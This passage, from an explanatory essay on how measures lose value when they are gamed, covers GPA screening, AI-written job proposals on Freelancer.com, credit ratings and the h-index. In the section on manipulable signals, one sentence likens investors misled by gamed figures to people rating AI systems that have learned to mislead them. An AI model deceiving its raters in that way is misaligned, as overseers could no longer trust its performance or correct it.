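Probably not many employers changed their minds over the winter. About 168 employers answered the GPA question in the spring, and at most 237 in the autumn. Even if the samples were random, chance could easily produce a gap of eight or nine points at that size. The mix of respondents also changed, since companies outside NACE made up 32 per cent of the autumn sample and 19 per cent of the spring one. That change can't explain much by itself, because to produce the gap, non-members would have to be about 60 percentage points more likely than members to screen by GPA.

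The safest comparison is autumn with autumn. On that basis, the share of employers screening by GPA rose from its 2022 low to 46 or 47 per cent in 2024, then fell to 42 per cent in 2025, the latest figure, from NACE's *Employer Use of Skills-Based Hiring Practices Grows*. The apparent rise from 38.1 to 42 per cent compares a spring figure with an autumn one, and NACE's *Job Outlook 2026 Spring Update* (2026) has no figure for GPA screening to extend the spring series. The partial rebound since 2023 may be real, but it is hard to tell from noise, whereas the fall of more than 30 points since 2019 is far too large to be sampling error.

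The samples are not random, however. The 42 per cent figure comes from 183 employers, mostly large organisations. Of these, 170 were NACE members, about 23 per cent of those eligible to respond. In the spring 2026 survey, which had a similar number of respondents, 37 per cent had more than 10,000 employees and only 15 per cent had 500 or fewer. The use of GPA screening varies a good deal even within this group. In autumn 2021, NACE found that 46.3 per cent of all respondents screened by GPA, compared with 68.2 per cent of those with 10,000 to 20,000 employees. These surveys therefore mostly cover big companies that recruit on campus, and provide little evidence about the small firms where many graduates start.

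### Why they stopped

The timing is odd if employers were reacting to grade inflation. A's at Harvard rose from 24 to 40 per cent of grades between 2005 and 2015, and over the second half of that period about 70 per cent of employers or more kept screening by GPA. NACE's figures for 2011 to 2017, reproduced in *Fourth Quarter Board Report* (Chamberlain, 2017), show that the share fell from 78.3 per cent in 2013 to 67.1 per cent in 2014 and then rose for three years in a row. By 2019 it was 73.3 per cent, close to its 2012 level, but it halved over the next four years. Nothing in the grade figures marks 2019 as a turning point, though employers might have tolerated inflation until it passed some threshold.

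The cut-offs are stronger evidence. An employer who believes that grades have drifted upward can easily keep using them and ask for a higher GPA. But the usual cut-off was 3.0 in both 2017 and 2021, and the employers who used a different one moved towards lower GPAs. NACE reported that in earlier surveys these employers had split evenly between higher and lower cut-offs, but in 2021 fewer than 9 per cent of employers asked for more than 3.0 and almost 20 per cent asked for less. Employers who lower their cut-offs while grades are rising are trying to consider more applicants.

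NACE's own explanations fit this better, and it did not mention grade inflation in any of them. In 2021 it thought the decline was "almost certainly being driven by employers diversifying their workforces", and that many employers saw the GPA as a barrier to employment and a poor guide to who can do the job. Later that year it added that screening by GPA disadvantaged students who work while studying, and that competition for talent was making employers reconsider how they first screen candidates. In later reports, NACE put more emphasis on skills.

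An employer short of applicants gains little from a rule that turns some of them away, but competition for graduates can account for only part of the fall in GPA screening. NACE's *Job Outlook 2024* (2023), which lists hiring plans back to 2017, shows that they were weak in the autumn of 2020, when 31 per cent of employers expected to cut their hiring of graduates. By the following spring the share screening by GPA had already dropped to 56.6 per cent, so almost half of the eventual decline came before the hiring boom. The rest came during the boom. About 60 per cent of employers planned to hire more graduates in the autumn of 2021, and half still did a year later.

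Most employers that had stopped screening by grades did not resume when the hiring boom ended. In autumn 2023 only 28 per cent of employers planned to hire more graduates, and in autumn 2025 the largest group of respondents to NACE's *Job Outlook 2026* (2025) called the market for graduates merely "fair". Employers have more use for a quick filter when they have more applicants per post, so if a shortage of applicants had been the only reason for dropping it, screening should have returned to something like its old level. Timing is also a problem for the diversity explanation. If NACE kept to its usual calendar, it had finished surveying employers about the class of 2020 by March of that year, so the first ten points of the fall would predate that summer's protests over racial justice.

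The claim that GPA is a poor guide to job performance may matter most for the optimistic argument. It is about how informative grades are, and it could be true even if no one had gamed them. A signal can be weak from the start, and its users can take decades to find out. A 1996 meta-analysis by Philip Roth and colleagues found a raw correlation of only about 0.16 between grades and job performance. The correlation rose into the 0.30s after they corrected for errors in measuring performance and for employers observing only the people they hired.

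The second correction explains how an employer can sincerely conclude that grades are useless. A company that hires only people with high grades sees only how graduates with similar grades perform. It may then drop a signal that had been useful, and its own records would appear to support the decision.

### What employers look at instead

NACE calls the replacement skills-based hiring, in which employers judge candidates on whether they can show the skills a job needs, with less regard to degrees or GPAs. In its autumn 2025 survey, 70 per cent of employers used it, up from 65 per cent a year earlier, and NACE concluded that it had "partly supplanted GPA as a screening tool". But NACE first asked about it in autumn 2024, after GPA screening had stopped falling, so these surveys can't show whether skills-based hiring rose as the use of grades declined.

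The term also covers many things that employers did anyway. In the spring of 2025, 87 per cent of the employers who said they hired by skills used interviews about past behaviour, while fewer than a quarter had a test of their own. Employers apply a GPA cut-off earlier, when they decide whom to interview. In the latest survey, only 65 per cent of skills-based employers, or about 45 per cent of all respondents, used the skills-based approach at that stage.

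A comparison of employers who screen by GPA with those who do not gives a better idea of what took its place. In the spring 2025 survey the two groups considered these other factors:

| Factor | Employers that screen by GPA (64) | Employers that do not (103) |
|---|---|---|
| Academic major | 92% | 94% |
| Internship in the industry | 84% | 85% |
| Industry experience | 80% | 84% |
| Internship with the employer | 73% | 78% |
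| Proficiency in key competencies | 72% | 78% |
| Leadership position | 67% | 70% |
| Extracurricular activities | 66% | 65% |
| Volunteer work | 34% | 43% |
| School's reputation | 41% | 27% |

Employers with and without a GPA filter rely on nearly the same other criteria, such as a student's major and internships, which suggests that most of those who gave up the filter just removed one item from their list. The only sign of substitution is in competencies such as communication and teamwork. In autumn 2023, 78 per cent of employers that didn't screen by GPA considered these, compared with 62 per cent of those that did. The gap was about six points in both 2025 surveys. The surveys do not follow the same employers over time, so they cannot show what any one company did after it dropped its cut-off.

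An employer who drops the cut-off may still consider grades. NACE also asks employers how much certain attributes influence their choice between two otherwise equal candidates, on a scale from 1 to 5. A GPA of 3.0 or above scored 3.1 for the class of 2022, 2.9 for 2023 and 3.0 for 2024, while an internship with the employer scored 4.4 or 4.5 each year. Grades therefore had a modest influence on these choices, which stayed about the same while the share of employers using grades as a filter fell by roughly eight percentage points. For the class of 2026, GPA ranked below general work experience, leadership and extracurricular activities (Gray, 2026, *Internship Experience Often the Deciding Factor Between Equal Candidates*).

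NACE's surveys record what employers value, not how their recruits turned out, so they cannot show whether these are better signals. Research on selection in general is mixed. When Paul Sackett and colleagues re-estimated the accuracy of common hiring methods in 2022, the most accurate was the structured interview, in which every candidate answers the same job-related questions and interviewers score the answers by a fixed scheme. Years of job experience was among the least accurate. A company that replaces a GPA cut-off with structured interviews has probably improved its hiring, while one that replaces it with a demand for two years' experience may have made it worse. *New Grads Struggle As Employers Raise The Bar For Entry-Level Jobs* (Michelle, 2026) describes recent graduates who say that entry-level posts increasingly require years of professional experience.

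An employer watches its own interns work for weeks, which gives it about as close a measure as it can get of how well they would do the job. But it learns this only about the students it took on, and it had to choose them when they had even less of a record. If it chose them by grades, the GPA still determines who gets the job, just one step earlier. If it relied on personal contacts or offered little pay, the students who gain are those whose families know people in the industry or can support them through a summer. That would be awkward, because NACE had given the burden on students with jobs as a reason for dropping the GPA.

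Some employers have since turned back to older signals. Angelo (2026), in *'Employers are increasingly turning to degree and GPA' in hiring*, cites a 2025 survey of more than 150 companies in which 26 per cent recruited from a short list of colleges, up from 17 per cent in 2022. Employers seem to link an applicant's college with their GPA. In NACE's surveys, too, those who screen by GPA are more likely to consider the school's reputation. A college's name has the advantage that applicants cannot easily polish it, unlike a CV or covering letter, which AI can now write.

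### British degree classes and American admission tests

British employers offer a similar case with a coarser signal. UK universities sort most honours graduates into only four classes, and recruiters traditionally asked for at least an upper second, the second highest. The share of graduates in England with a first, the top class, more than doubled in the decade to 2020–21. In surveys by the Institute of Student Employers, which represents graduate recruiters, the share of employers asking for an upper second fell from about three-quarters in 2014 to just under half in 2022.

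Here too, employers mostly gave other reasons. The accountancy firm PwC dropped its requirement in 2022 to attract a wider range of applicants. Its rival EY had replaced its own requirement with online tests in 2015, after its analysis found no evidence that success at university was associated with success in later professional exams. EY at least checked grades against an outcome. But because it had been hiring people who met the requirement, its analysis had the weakness described above and could not show how graduates with lower seconds would have done.

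The experience of selective US universities was closer to what the optimist describes, though in an unusual order. Most of them stopped requiring the SAT or ACT, the two national admission tests, in 2020 because the pandemic had closed test centres. This left them more dependent on high-school grades, which had risen for decades and bunched near the top among their applicants. MIT brought the requirement back in 2022, saying that scores, especially in mathematics, helped it predict who would succeed there. Dartmouth followed in 2024, after a study by its own professors found that test scores predicted first-year grades better than high-school grades did. Yale, Brown and Harvard restored test requirements the same year.

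These universities noticed that their information had got worse and acted on it within two to four years. They went back to a signal they had used for generations, so they didn't have to discover a better one, but applicants had been paying coaches to help them raise the old one all along. The Brazilian entrance exam discussed earlier suggests why returning to such a signal can still be worthwhile, since that exam's scores became better predictors when more depended on them.

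The universities could also check their choice, as few employers can, because they see first-year results for everyone they admit, in large numbers, and during the test-optional years they admitted people both with and without scores. Employers gave up a familiar filter just as quickly, which shows that habit doesn't always keep people using a signal. But they had no comparable evidence that the filter had got worse, and most had no replacement. The universities' evidence consisted of college grades, the measure that employers are supposed to have abandoned as uninformative. Within a single college, among students who take many of the same courses, those grades were still good enough to choose between two other signals.

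## A fast collapse: job applications written with AI

Grades rose over decades, which makes it hard to tell whether employers who stopped screening by them were reacting to inflation. Cover letters are an easier case, because software that could write them for anyone appeared on a known date. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Half of British graduates looking for work use AI to write their applications, up from 38 per cent in 2024, according to Korn Ferry's *AI Job Applications Spur… In-Person Interviews?*

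The best evidence comes from Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where employers post small jobs, such as building a website, and freelancers bid for them. A bid consists of a price and a short written proposal, which serves as a cover letter. In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes the proposal from the job post and the freelancer's profile. Employers cannot see who has used it. Before then, tailoring a proposal to a job took some effort, and freelancers who could do the job well had more reason to make that effort. The proposal could therefore help employers identify them, just as schooling in Spence's model helps employers identify able workers even if it teaches them nothing.

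### What a tailored letter was worth

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted on the site between January 2021 and July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250. To measure how closely each proposal was tailored to its job, they had a language model score it 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine questions. Five questions concern the particular job, such as whether the applicant has clearly read the post and understands how complex the task is. These count double, but they score zero if the proposal is almost a copy of another one by the same worker. The other four concern general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. The total runs from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

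They then worked out what price cut would improve a worker's chance of being hired as much as a more tailored proposal would. Before ChatGPT, one standard deviation of tailoring was worth a cut of about $26, on jobs where the average winning bid was $113. Employers cared mainly about fit to the job, which was worth about $27 when scored separately, compared with about $7 for general quality.

Employers had good reason to value tailoring. The same worker scored higher on proposals that took longer, and workers who had taken longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average worker spent only about a minute and a half reading the post and writing the proposal. That was enough effort to make the proposal informative, but very little for software to replace.

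| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score (0 to 18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of the scores | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Value to employers of one standard deviation more tailoring | $26 | $15 |
| Value to employers of one standard deviation more reputation | $28 | $46 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star result for each point of tailoring | 1.7 percentage points | None detectable |

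Tailoring scores varied more than before, because proposals written with the site's tool averaged 11.9 points while many other workers still sent generic ones. But these differences no longer helped employers predict who would do good work. Workers who spent longer on a proposal were still more likely to earn five stars, but employers could not see how long they had spent, and among users of the tool these workers now had lower tailoring scores.

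Tailoring almost entirely stopped predicting five-star results. The later estimate of this link comes from only 1,659 hired workers, but that is enough to rule out a link even a third as strong as the old one. Employers' trust in tailoring, measured by what they would pay, fell by only about 40 per cent. They therefore seem to have corrected in the right direction but not far enough, and in 2024 they still favoured applicants for tailoring that no longer predicted good work. As with grades, however, results exist only for the people employers hired, so this comparison may understate how much employers could learn from letters.

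### A reaction within a month

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the months around the tool's launch, using 5.8 million bids for jobs in web programming and internet marketing. They measured tailoring more simply, by how much vocabulary the letter shared with the job post, giving rarer words more weight. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use the tool, so the others served as a comparison group. GPT-4, a much better model than the original ChatGPT, had come out a month before the launch, and the comparison depends on its effect having settled by then.

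Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using it raised tailoring by about 1.3. Workers who had written the most generic letters gained the most. Their letters became more like those of better writers, although their ability to do the job had not changed.

Employers on the site often contact a few applicants before choosing one, which Cui and colleagues call a callback. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52 per cent (51 per cent in the earlier version of the paper), and the link with job offers disappeared. The effect on callbacks was modest even before the launch, when a letter one standard deviation more tailored than another had about half a percentage point more chance of a callback and the average chance was around 7 per cent. Afterwards the advantage was about a quarter of a point.

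The fall appeared in the first month and lasted until September 2023, when the data end. The link with callbacks weakened by 70 per cent for letters written with the tool and by 36 per cent for letters written without it. The difference suggests that employers could sometimes recognise the tool's style. Some applicants who did not use the tool may have used ChatGPT, but those who wrote every word themselves probably lost credit too, because they could not prove it.

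The speed is surprising, because few employers on the site hire repeatedly. In the model of trust described earlier, users learn how much to trust a score by comparing it with results, and most of these employers had no results to compare. Employers who had hired on the site before the launch cut their reliance on tailoring by 51 per cent, but those who had not also cut theirs by more than a quarter. Cui and colleagues suggest that this second group had heard about generative AI, or noticed how many polished letters they were getting. Users can apparently discount a signal without checking its accuracy if they know it has become easy to produce. The lack of checking may also explain why employers misjudged how much to discount it.

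Employers gave more weight to reputation instead. The site computes a reputation score from each worker's past jobs and reviews, and the link between that score and callbacks strengthened by 22 per cent. The score's link with final offers and employers' sensitivity to price hardly changed. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the shares of jobs that employers filled and workers completed. The market kept working during those few months, although some completed jobs may have gone to weaker workers than before.

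### Reading for what AI does not improve

Recruiters filling permanent posts read longer letters than employers on Freelancer.com, and may look for things that a language model cannot easily supply. In the spring of 2024, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues tested this with 137 students at two Dutch universities (*Labor Market Signals*). Each student wrote a cover letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. Only some could use ChatGPT, and recruiters from the four companies marked the letters without knowing this.

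ChatGPT raised the marks by just over 0.2 standard deviations, and by more for weaker applicants, but did not make recruiters more likely to favour an interview. It improved the standard parts of the letters, such as introductions and conclusions, but recruiters cared most about clarity and why the applicant wanted the job. The passages on motivation got no better, although students repeatedly asked ChatGPT for help with them. The letters had 39 per cent fewer grammatical mistakes but longer words, and recruiters found them no clearer overall.

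A careful reader may therefore be able to rely on the parts of a signal that are hardest to game. This may not last, because the students used GPT-3.5, which is much weaker than current models, and a better model may write convincingly about motivation. The sample was also small, so the study could have missed a modest effect on interviews.

In a second experiment, the same researchers had 401 recruiters judge some of these letters. Some recruiters learned which letters involved ChatGPT, while others learned only that some did. Knowing made little difference to how they judged weak and average letters. But recruiters who knew that a person had written a high-quality letter without help rated it higher and were more likely to want to interview the writer. Good writing still counted as evidence about the applicant when recruiters knew who had written it. Recruiters who had to guess did no better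 than chance, so in practice the best unaided writers lose this advantage.

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) uses a formal model to show that applicants' access to AI can increase or decrease an evaluator's mistakes. For example, AI might help a good programmer whose poor written English would otherwise lead employers to underestimate their work.

### Interviews, tests and references

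Many employers now distrust applications in general. In a 2025 survey by the recruitment software company Greenhouse, cited by LeadDev, 91 per cent of American hiring managers had caught or suspected candidates using AI to misrepresent themselves. Axios' *Companies embrace in-person interviews to dodge the chatbots* (2025) reports that Google, Cisco and McKinsey have responded by bringing back face-to-face interviews for part of their hiring. At one Dallas recruitment firm, the share of client requests for such interviews rose from an estimated 5 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025.

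Merely asking candidates to interview in person can reduce their number. ASE's *Why HR Is Returning to the In Person Interview* describes the request as a filter, because fraudulent candidates and those who depend on AI coaching often withdraw. But people also withdraw because they live far away or cannot take a day off work, and the employer may never learn why a candidate withdrew.

Other employers are turning to tests. TechRound reports that in a 2026 survey by the recruitment technology company Willo, 41 per cent of respondents were moving away from hiring that starts with a CV, and another 10 per cent had largely replaced CVs with tests of skills and responses to realistic scenarios. Willo surveyed only a little over 100 hiring professionals, and it stands to gain from the trend because it runs candidate interviews on its own platform.

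These methods take more time and money than reading a letter. *Recruitment Is Broken*, from SHRM, the American association of human resources professionals, reports that the average cost and time per hire both rose over the three years to 2025. The rise coincided with the spread of generative AI, but that does not show that AI caused it. On Freelancer.com, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards, and Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers seriously considered about 17 of them. A 15-minute call with each of the 17 would take more than four hours, for a job that pays about $108.

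Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* therefore presents live conversations and tests mainly as a solution for more valuable jobs. Galdin also suggests hiring someone for the first tenth of a job before offering the rest. Like an internship, this trial tests only people the employer has already chosen.

References are cheaper. Judd Kessler, an economist at Wharton, argues in Knowledge at Wharton that it doesn't matter if a former employer uses AI to write one, as long as they stand behind it. In a trial he ran with Sara Heller, randomly chosen young people received a short letter of recommendation from the supervisor of their summer job. Their employment was 4.5 per cent higher over the next year, and their earnings were 4.9 per cent higher over four years. The trial shows that a reference helps the person who has one, but not that employers ended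 up with better workers. Kessler also recommends meeting current employees for coffee, because an applicant can't use the same hour to pursue a job elsewhere. These meetings are easiest to arrange for people who already have contacts in the industry.

### Newcomers without a record

People need some work experience before they can have references or reputation scores. The summer-job trial suggests that a little may be enough. But on Freelancer.com, newcomers compete with workers who have long review histories, and a good letter had been one of the few ways to make up for an empty profile.

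To estimate who loses when letters stop counting, Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which writing carries no signal and everything else stays as it was before ChatGPT. Their best-known figures come from this simulation, not from observed hiring. In the simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Newcomers are nearly 7 per cent less likely to be hired, and workers with high reputations are 2 per cent more likely.

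Employers in the simulation choose badly because the remaining information is poor. Reputation, country and time of application together explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability. Price also misleads them, because more able workers tend to have higher costs and cannot bid as low.

The size of these effects depends on how Galdin and Silbert define ability. They infer it from the effort workers put into proposals, assuming that able workers find this effort easier. Their measure leaves out what employers can learn from reputation alone. The real change was probably milder, since employers in 2024 still gave some weight to tailored proposals and could question applicants in private messages.

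The estimates do suggest why newcomers are exposed. Within each of Galdin and Silbert's 14 groups, defined by region and time of application, newcomers have higher average ability in this sense than workers with high reputations, so they had more to gain from employers who read their letters. Newcomers can still build a record by bidding very low, but that is more expensive than spending two minutes on a careful letter. The model implies that more than a quarter of all workers would take a job at a loss, which Galdin and Silbert attribute largely to the value of a reputation.

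Real employers have not shut newcomers out. Newcomers sent 13 per cent of all applications before ChatGPT and 21 per cent afterwards, and their share of the applications that employers considered rose from 8 to 15 per cent. But many more newcomers were competing for about the same number of jobs, and the employers who considered them now gave more weight to reputation, which newcomers lacked.

The optimistic argument is that users will look for a better signal because they lose out when a bad one misleads them. In the simulation, employers as a group lose almost nothing. Workers have to compete harder on price, so wages fall by 5 per cent, which roughly makes up for the weaker work. The loss falls on workers, whose total gains from the market drop by 4 per cent. Any single employer would still profit from spotting an able worker, but employers as a group have little reason to demand that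 the site repair its signals.

Employers discounted the letters within months, but the reputation score they relied on instead, which they had always had, was also no better a guide than before. In 2024 they gave it about 50% more weight than they had before ChatGPT, yet a higher score predicted a five-star result no more strongly, and perhaps slightly less. Even this comparison makes the score look more useful than it is, because past ratings are part of the score.

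## Why a degraded measure stays in use

Employers on Freelancer.com were well placed to stop trusting tailored proposals. Many could tell that the proposals had become easy to write, and each employer stood to gain from hiring better. No rule required them to read the proposals, and each could stop relying on them without waiting for other employers to do the same. When one of these conditions is missing, a measure can become much less informative and still stay in use for years.

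### Strong figures just before the end

Some users have nothing to check a measure against. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021) models a venture capital investor who funds a startup without knowing whether it is good. She keeps receiving noisy performance reports, such as subscriber numbers, and occasionally gets a chance to pull out. A good startup produces strong reports without trying, but a bad one can match them at a cost, for instance through special promotions, and wants the funding to last as long as possible. The investor earns nothing from the reports, which matter to her only as evidence of whether the startup is good.

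The investor pulls out once the probability that the startup is bad passes a cutoff. A bad startup that cares enough about the future games the measure most when its reputation is at that cutoff, because a slight improvement there decides whether she keeps funding it. It games less when she is confident in it, because it has little to gain from better figures, and when she is almost certain to leave, because better figures would not change her decision.

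Let p be the probability that the startup is bad, and let a, between 0 and 1, be how fully a bad startup imitates a good one. If a good startup's performance is 1, the performance that an outsider should expect is

1 − p + pa

Growing suspicion raises p, which lowers expected performance, but it also raises a, which increases expected performance. Ekmekci and colleagues prove that the second effect is larger just below the cutoff if chances to pull out are frequent enough. The following figures come from solving their equations with the values in their illustration, where the cutoff is 0.565.

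| Probability that the startup is bad (p) | How fully a bad startup imitates a good one (a) | Expected performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 0.565 (cutoff) | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.64 | 0 | 0.36 |

When the investor is about to leave, the reports look as good as those of a startup she is 90 per cent sure of. She knows how much a bad startup would be gaming and discounts the reports accordingly, but she then learns very little from them. Her rate of learning is proportional to (1 − a)², so at the cutoff, when she most needs to know, she learns at about 3 per cent of the speed she would without gaming.

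More precise reports can make this worse. If the investor can pull out at short notice and the reports have nearly no noise, a bad startup imitates a good one almost completely, and she does no better than she would with no reports. If she can pull out only rarely, the startup has less to fear from a bad report and games less, so precise reports help her. As with the employers who adjust their trust slowly, the user of a measure can gain from being unable to react at once.

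Ekmekci and colleagues cite companies that reported spectacular figures as suspicion of them grew. The Chinese coffee chain Luckin Coffee reported selling 470 per cent more items in the third quarter of 2019 than a year earlier, and its share price fell 75 per cent the following April, when it admitted to fabricating sales. The blood-testing company Theranos claimed annual revenues of $100 million in 2014, about a thousand times the true figure. These cases fit the model but do not test it, because they leave out companies that failed without a late spike and companies whose spikes were genuine.

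The investor in the model abandons the startup rather than the reports, however bad the reports get. She would need an independent check to find out that the reports had become unreliable, as Luckin's investors eventually got. In January 2020 the short-seller Muddy Waters circulated an anonymous report for which investigators had counted customers in more than 11,000 hours of video from Luckin's shops. Without such a check, a user who sees figures improving cannot tell recovery from gaming. People who rate the answers of AI systems that have learned to mislead them face the same problem.

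### Users who do not bear the loss

Even a user who notices that a measure has degraded may have little reason to care. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, compare failing proxies in brains, companies and animal courtship, and argue that a proxy can drift only so far if selection also acts on whoever uses it. In their example, the management of a company whose goal is profit judges the sales department by revenue, and the department judges its staff by the number of phone calls they make. Staff can make more calls by hanging up before the customer has decided to buy. If they do this often enough, revenue and then profit fall, until a manager changes the measure or the company goes bankrupt. Competition between companies therefore limits how bad the measures can get at every level within them.

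Institutions without such competition lack this limit, and John and colleagues expect their proxies to drift further and for longer. They illustrate this with a Soviet factory that met a target for the number of nails by making millions of flimsy ones and, when planners switched the target to weight, made a single enormous nail. They call the story apocryphal, so it isn't evidence for the claim.

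Another of their cases suggests that institutions can abandon a failed measure without pressure from competitors. In 1902 French officials in Hanoi paid for dead rats, then switched to paying one cent per tail as the corpses piled up. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, and some residents bred rats for the reward. The officials had no competitors, but they could see that the scheme had failed, and they ended it. Institutions that rely on test scores or satisfaction surveys often cannot see when those measures have failed.

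Competition is not always enough to remove a degraded measure either. The American bank Wells Fargo pushed its staff so hard to sell additional products that they opened accounts without customers' knowledge. The bank had many competitors but remained profitable, and the practice went on for years before ending under pressure from regulators and the press. Much of the harm fell on customers, whereas competition corrects a company only through the company's own losses, and only once those are large enough to matter beside everything else that affects its profits.

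John and colleagues acknowledge that a degraded measure can survive when competition is weak, when better information would cost more than it is worth, or when a form of gaming is too recent for the market to have penalized it. They also observe that economists tend to treat the survival of a business practice as evidence that it works. For example, most companies pay fixed wages rather than wages tied to measured performance, which economists explain by the risk of gaming. That explanation is plausible, but inferring that a practice works because it has survived assumes that competition has already removed practices that don't work, so the inference cannot show that competition removes bad measures.

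Even where competition works well, it ties a company's measures to profit, which is itself a proxy. John and colleagues treat price and profit as society's proxies for welfare. Both can diverge from welfare, for example when a factory's customers pay nothing for the damage its emissions do to others. A manager's bonus may then follow profit perfectly even as profit diverges from welfare. A carbon tax is one way to realign the two, but a government has to impose it. The market doesn't correct the problem because the people harmed don't choose the measure.

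### Measures written into rules

A regulator can also require people to use a measure. Credit ratings are the best-known example. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, with AAA as the top grade. In 1936 American bank regulators barred banks from holding bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, began letting brokers hold less capital against bonds with high ratings from approved agencies. Similar rules spread to insurers and money-market funds.

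These rules made a high rating valuable whether or not it was accurate. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy described ratings as regulatory licences that borrowers paid for so that regulated investors could buy their bonds. Borrowers began paying the agencies in the 1970s.

Before 2008, people who followed the bond market knew that credit ratings ranked companies' risk fairly well over long periods, with low-rated companies defaulting far more often than high-rated ones. They also knew that ratings could be slow to change. The agencies rated the energy company Enron safe enough for banks to hold until four days before its 2001 bankruptcy, even though its bond prices had already collapsed.

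Ratings of securities built from mortgages had a much shorter record. The economists Adam Ashcraft, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and James Vickery later studied the ratings of securities issued between 2001 and 2007. They found that the ratings contained useful information, but that standards slipped from 2005 onwards. They also found that a simple model using data available at the time could pick out securities that would do worse than their ratings implied. According to the official inquiry into the financial crisis, Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

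Even before the crisis, many investors did not fully trust the ratings, since AAA mortgage securities often paid more interest than AAA company bonds. But the rules treated the two alike, so an investor who distrusted the rating could still profit from it. Bo Becker and Victoria Ivashina found that American insurers, whose capital requirements depend on ratings, tended to buy the highest-yielding bonds within each rating grade, which are generally the riskiest. Although the insurers used the ratings, they benefited from the errors because they could earn more without holding more capital.

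The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 removed references to credit ratings from several federal laws and told every federal agency to replace them in its own regulations with another standard. Bank regulators now require banks to judge for themselves whether a borrower can pay, and their capital rules use formulas, along with country risk scores from the OECD, an association of mostly rich countries. The SEC was still deleting references in 2023. The Act also exposed rating agencies to lawsuits over ratings quoted in offering documents, so they refused to let borrowers quote them. Sales of bonds backed by car loans promptly stalled because an SEC rule required their offering documents to include ratings, and the SEC had to suspend the rule.

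Federal rules therefore rely on ratings far less than they did, but the use of ratings in practice has not fallen nearly as much. State regulators, whom the Act did not bind, replaced ratings with outside modelling for insurers' mortgage securities but still use ratings for most other bonds. Ramin Baghai, Bo Becker and Stefan Pitschner found that bond funds' investment mandates continued to refer to ratings. When the Federal Reserve bought corporate bonds to calm the markets in 2020, it used the agencies' ratings to decide which bonds qualified.

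Investors kept using ratings after the rules changed, which suggests that the rules were not the only thing keeping ratings in use. They may have kept them because ratings of ordinary company bonds are still informative, or because investors and fund managers need a standard that both can look up. Changing the rules lets users abandon a measure, but they still need a reason to do so and an alternative.

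### Users who cannot switch alone

A measure can also last because each user depends on what the others think of it. John and colleagues give an example from biology. Suppose a long tail is no sign of a peacock's health, but most peahens prefer it. A peahen who ignores tails will tend to have short-tailed sons, and other peahens will pass them over, so she does better by sharing the common preference.

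Princeton University tried to hold down its grades on its own. Other universities did not follow, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it gave up the policy. Harvard's planned cap on A's will run a similar risk if its rivals keep their grades high.

Citation metrics may be a case in which a user loses by departing from what others do, whereas the small college in the earlier admissions example gained by it. The best-known citation metric is the h-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005. A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. Universities use it in hiring and promotion, and funders use it in awarding grants.

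Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, tested the h-index against scientific awards such as Nobel prizes and membership of national academies. They took the 1,000 most cited researchers they could match in each of biology, computer science, economics and physics, and collected their publications and citations from the databases Scopus and Google Scholar. About a quarter of these researchers had won at least one award. For each year, Koltun and Hafner ranked the researchers by h-index and by awards, and measured the agreement with Kendall's τ (tau), which is the share of pairs of researchers that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means full agreement and 0 means none.

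| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| h-index and awards, physics (Scopus) | 0.34 (2010) | 0.00 (2019) |
| h-index and awards, all fields and both databases | 0.27 (1989) | 0.16 (2019) |
| h-index and awards five years later, all fields and both databases | 0.32 (2004) | 0.24 (2014) |
| Fractional h-index and awards, all fields and both databases | 0.28 (1989) | 0.32 (2019) |

Leaving ties aside, the two rankings of physicists agreed on about two-thirds of pairs in 2010 and half in 2019, which is the rate expected by chance. The main change over this time was in authorship. Highly cited physicists' average number of co-authors per paper rose from 121 in 2004 to 952 in 2019, because large experiments list every member on every paper and each member gets full credit for the citations. The fractional index in the last row divides each paper's citations by its number of authors before computing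 h, so a paper with 6,000 citations and 3,000 authors counts as having two citations.

Gaming may explain little of the h-index's loss of information, though Koltun and Hafner did not test this. A physicist who joins a large experiment usually does so because the experiment needs thousands of people. The h-index still became less informative across the four fields when Koltun and Hafner removed everyone who averaged more than 100 co-authors, so the giant experiments are only the extreme case of a wider change.

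The zero for physics also comes from an unusual group. The most cited physicists of 2020 include many members of large experiments, who made the list because of the same shared credit, so the h-index may still separate strong from weak physicists in general. Awards are an imperfect standard too, because they reflect the tastes of committees and often come decades after the work.

Even so, the study offered a better measure that users could compute from the same data. Suppose a university adopts it alone and is choosing between a physicist with an h-index of 80 and a fractional index of 15, and another with 40 and 30. It may think the second is the better scientist, but if funders and ranking organisations still count ordinary citations, the first will bring in more grants and raise the university's standing. The second is the better choice only if enough funders and ranking organisations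 switch too. In Springer Nature's *How are researchers currently assessed?*, an Indian researcher complained that institutes are keener on numbers because these directly affect their rankings.

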